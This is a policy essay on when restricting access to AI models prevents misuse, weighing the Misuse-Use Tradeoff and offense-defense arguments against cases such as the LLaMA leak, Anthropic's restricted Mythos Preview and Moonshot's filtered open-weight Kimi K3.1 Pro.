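By the end of 2019, anyone could download GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights of its successor, GPT-3, private and from June 2020 let customers use the model only through an API. It said it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for spam, harassment or fake grassroots campaigns. Hosting the model also let OpenAI charge for it, so the decision is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thought GPT-3 was.

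A developer that hosts its model can also limit access to people it has vetted, or give everyone a version whose safeguards refuse or divert dangerous requests. A developer that shares the weights has fewer options. It can vet the people who receive them, as the Grover team did, and hope that no one passes them on. Or it can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model is worse at the harmful task.

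### What a restriction costs

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, by Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, sets out when limits on a model are justified. Nearly every limit also hinders honest users, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They describe misuse as a chain: someone gets the ability to do harm, uses it, and the use then hurts somebody. Society mostly intervenes late in this chain, because by then it is easier to tell a crime from ordinary activity.

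Intervening after a model has produced text can work well. In 2019 a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they were written. The US government's website for federal comments has since added checks to keep out automated submissions, and these work whichever model wrote the text.

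Anderljung and Hazell think that limiting the model itself is justified when later defences are too weak, when the harm is large, and when the limit spares most honest users. To judge a particular limit, they multiply two ratios:

(harm from misuse / value of honest use) × (share of misuse prevented / share of honest use lost)

A result above 1 means that the limit prevents more harm than it destroys benefit. (The paper's prose turns the second ratio upside down, but its formula and examples use it this way round.)

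Suppose people make a million honest requests and 1,000 malicious ones, and each malicious request does 100 times as much harm as an honest one does good. The first ratio is then 0.1.

| Restriction (invented numbers) | Misuse prevented | Honest use lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Filter for phishing emails | 20% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Filter for hacking | 60% | 1% | 6 |
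| The same hacking filter, if 90% of the blocked misuse succeeds with another model | 6% | 1% | 0.6 |

The phishing filter performs poorly because a fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest keeping advanced models behind an API and investigating accounts that repeatedly produce suspicious text. This approach affects honest users much less than blocking the text would, and a pattern across many emails is better evidence of misuse than a single email.

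### Attackers, defenders and patches

An open release can also help the people trying to prevent misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers.

Attackers gain from published knowledge only if they can apply it and would not have got it anyway. The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Who gains also depends on what a developer publishes. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who nearly had it already, while finished weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

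Publication helps defenders if a fix exists and they can distribute it easily. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send out the repair automatically, which is why security researchers usually publish the flaws they find. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe thought most misuse of AI would exploit weaknesses of this kind, and tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

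Their paper predates models that can break into computers unaided. Applied to those models, its argument leads to the odd conclusion that delaying release is most valuable for hacking, because that is where defence is most practical. If defenders get the model first, they can repair flaws before attackers can use it to find them. Delaying a model that writes better propaganda gives defenders much less to do, apart from warning people.

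Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to decide. That is the right question for a regulator, who can bind everyone. A single developer will find it harder to act on, because if its rivals publish anyway, holding back inconveniences its own customers and protects nobody. But no developer will ever wait if they all reason this way.

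### Three decisions

Meta, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, each restricted a model partly because of possible misuse. They had very different amounts of evidence.

| Model | Evidence of added risk from the developer | What became of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | None about misuse | Someone leaked the weights about a week later |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Working attacks on every major operating system and browser | After nine weeks, Anthropic released a public version with safeguards and a separate version for vetted users |
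| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | A hacking score of 90.5% with the dangerous training material and 81% without it | Anyone can download the weights |

Meta said it was limiting LLaMA to approved researchers in order to prevent misuse. The paper that introduced the model reported tests for toxic language, bias and truthfulness, which do not measure what a propagandist or fraudster would gain. Models nearly as good were already free to download, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no surge in misuse after LLaMA leaked.

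The leak of Meta's first Llama model is the closest thing to an experiment on removing a restriction, but it is a poor one because nobody could count how often the leaked model was misused. Even if every researcher had kept the file secret, the restriction would have delayed public access to a Llama model by about five months, because Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023.

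Anthropic had much stronger evidence for restricting Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it announced that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the members as a few major technology companies.

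A restricted model is hard for outsiders to check. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected hype because Anthropic advertised a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. The UK AI Security Institute did test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

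The most careful public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them on exploiting flaws, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausibly three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equal based on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

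The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. In curl, heavily checked free software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

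The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and models that were already public could do much of that. Attackers also need to exploit them, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at this. The division is not perfect, because a working attack also helps a defender confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI also thinks the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws may be its low rate of false alarms.

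Mozilla had early access to the model and reported that the model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, as Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He treats Mozilla as an exception, because elsewhere attackers with similar tools will probably find the same flaws before repairs reach users. That is a fair reason to doubt that AI will secure software in general, but Mozilla's results suggest that giving defenders the model first was useful, though nobody can say how many attacks it prevented.

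In June, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with two models. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, and restricted access to Mythos 5. By November the Fable and Mythos lines shared one underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the Mythos version.

Vetting customers helps when filters alone cannot tell a harmful request from a legitimate one. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the best ways to hack a particular network. The person may be an attacker or one of the network's own security staff, and a check on the customer might show which when the wording of the request does not. However, small organisations with weak security may never apply for access, although they have as much to fear from hackers as a large technology company does.

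By August 2026, Anthropic had found only one case of misuse involving either line, in which someone collected a model's output to train another model. That is encouraging, but Fable had been publicly available for less than three months, and criminals may take longer to adopt a new tool.

### Removing the dangerous material

Moonshot wanted to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on vetting or monitoring users. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at hacking as this training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

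It then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each version received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. The version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the version Moonshot released.

Few developers publish results both with and without a restriction. This comparison shows that the restriction had little effect. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the two scores would correspond to about 54% and 43% per attempt, and an attacker could more than make up the difference by trying five times instead of three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less, and some tasks may have become impossible. But an attacker who can choose among many targets doesn't need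 to succeed at every task.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models the public had been able to use for at least three months. But closed models come with refusals, monitoring and the risk of a ban, so an attacker may be better off switching to a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors.

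The best open-weight alternative is a fairer baseline. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Against that baseline, the released Kimi added nothing to what attackers could already download, while the unfiltered version would have raised the best open score by about five points. Removing the material therefore had a small but worthwhile benefit.

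The same figures show how quickly such a baseline can rise. Kimi K3, from July 2026, scored 33.3%. By late October, DeepSeek and Moonshot each had an open model above 80%, so each company could argue that restricting its own model would do little while the other's was available.

Moonshot also argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Programmes like Project Glasswing often leave these organisations out. The argument is stronger for a model's ability to find flaws than for its ability to exploit them, which is what Moonshot's test measured. The company has since put the weights on the download site Hugging Face, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* shows, and cannot recall any copies that people have downloaded.

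### Does misuse just move to another model?

Rescorla thinks restricting open-weight models will not prevent their misuse, because capable ones are already widely available and criminals will not obey a rule against using them. He would concentrate on limiting the harm from misuse, for instance by securing the software in hospitals and power systems or by controlling the materials for chemical weapons.

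The companies' own reports show some misuse moving between models. OpenAI says malicious users may use different models at different stages of their work. The Chinese operators whom ChatGPT refused to help apparently carried on without it, and the autonomous influence campaigns of 2026 ran on open-weight models.

Users who switch models after being blocked can still end up with less help. If Anthropic is right that its weakest models gave the bird flu scientist little more than clerical help, blocking the stronger ones removed most of the benefit, though it didn't stop the scientist. But the scientist may have meant no harm, so the block may equally have hindered honest research.

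Cases like these show that some misuse moves elsewhere, but not how much of it does. A company can see when a blocked user comes back on a weaker model, and investigators sometimes find one who has moved to a rival company's model, but neither can detect a user who gives up.

Tests of hacking ability give a better idea of how much a blocked user would lose. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Kimi K3 with leading US models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

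| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine that the model exploited to run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

A hacker who had to switch to K3 would have lost a lot of capability. One success in ten can be enough for someone with many targets and cheap computing, but a score of zero out of 41 is harder to overcome by trying again. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the testers turned off the US models' safeguards, which a hacker using the public versions would have faced. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The simulated network also had no defenders, who in a real company might notice nine failed attempts before the tenth succeeded.

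Propagandists lose much less by switching to a model they can download. Musser found in 2023 that monitoring can raise a propagandist's costs only up to a limit, because the propagandist can download a slightly worse model instead. Better models have become free since then, so that limit is probably lower now.

Displacement also reduces the harm a restriction does to honest users. In the last row of the invented example, only malicious users switched to another model. If honest users switch just as easily, they also lose little, and the restriction has hardly any effect, good or bad. The worst case is when criminals switch and honest users can't, perhaps because a hospital won't let its staff run a model from an unfamiliar foreign company.

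Restrictions can also push misuse onto computers that no developer monitors. Anderljung and Hazell recommend measures besides prevention, such as keeping records that let investigators trace a text to the customer who generated it. A developer that watches suspicious users for a while may learn more than one that bans them immediately, but people may be harmed in the meantime.

### How long a restriction lasts

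Restricting one company's model loses most of its effect on misuse once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Open-weight models now match the general ability of the leading closed models after a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on December 3.

The gap seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3, scored about where the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI has put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

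If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, one would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so if open models keep to their usual pace, matching it could take until about June 2027. Both dates are rough guesses. The wait could be shorter if developers train on the output of one another's hosted models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best output of Anthropic's Fable. If it did, Fable's safeguards may still have limited what K3 could learn about hacking, since a model that refuses a task produces no good examples of it.

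A delay of six months to a year is long enough to repair a browser that updates itself, but it is much less useful for a hospital's old equipment, which may run for years without an update. Rescorla expects attackers to stay ahead of defenders for some time, partly because so much software has never been properly checked. The delay helps most if the developer gives early access to the maintainers of widely used software and those maintainers have the money and staff to make repairs.

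The repairs still help after an equally capable model becomes public. A model that was dangerous because it could exploit a hundred software flaws is less dangerous once programmers have fixed ninety of them. Attackers will then need a newer model or software that nobody has updated.

Propaganda or a fraudulent message that was persuasive in 2021 is usually still persuasive, although people can become more sceptical and warnings help a little. Models that anyone can download already write propaganda and phishing emails that work on some people, and restricting future models cannot make these existing models unavailable.

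The older models also need little equipment. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the computing power needed to reproduce several real disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. Most of the campaigns would run on a good consumer computer, and ten older graphics chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be enough for all of them. Puri concedes it is not fully proven that models this small could carry out every campaign successfully.

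Puri also found that ordinary business and scientific tasks, such as training a system that recommends products, needed more computing power than the malicious campaigns. A limit on computing power would therefore block honest companies before it was strict enough to stop the propagandists, which would make it very poorly targeted in Anderljung and Hazell's terms.

Withholding the next model would probably make little difference even to scams that rely on long conversations, which newer models handle better. The program that won more trust than human texters ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. If open models trail by only a few months, scammers can probably already download something as good. Removing their advertisements or delaying a victim's bank transfer could still cost them money.
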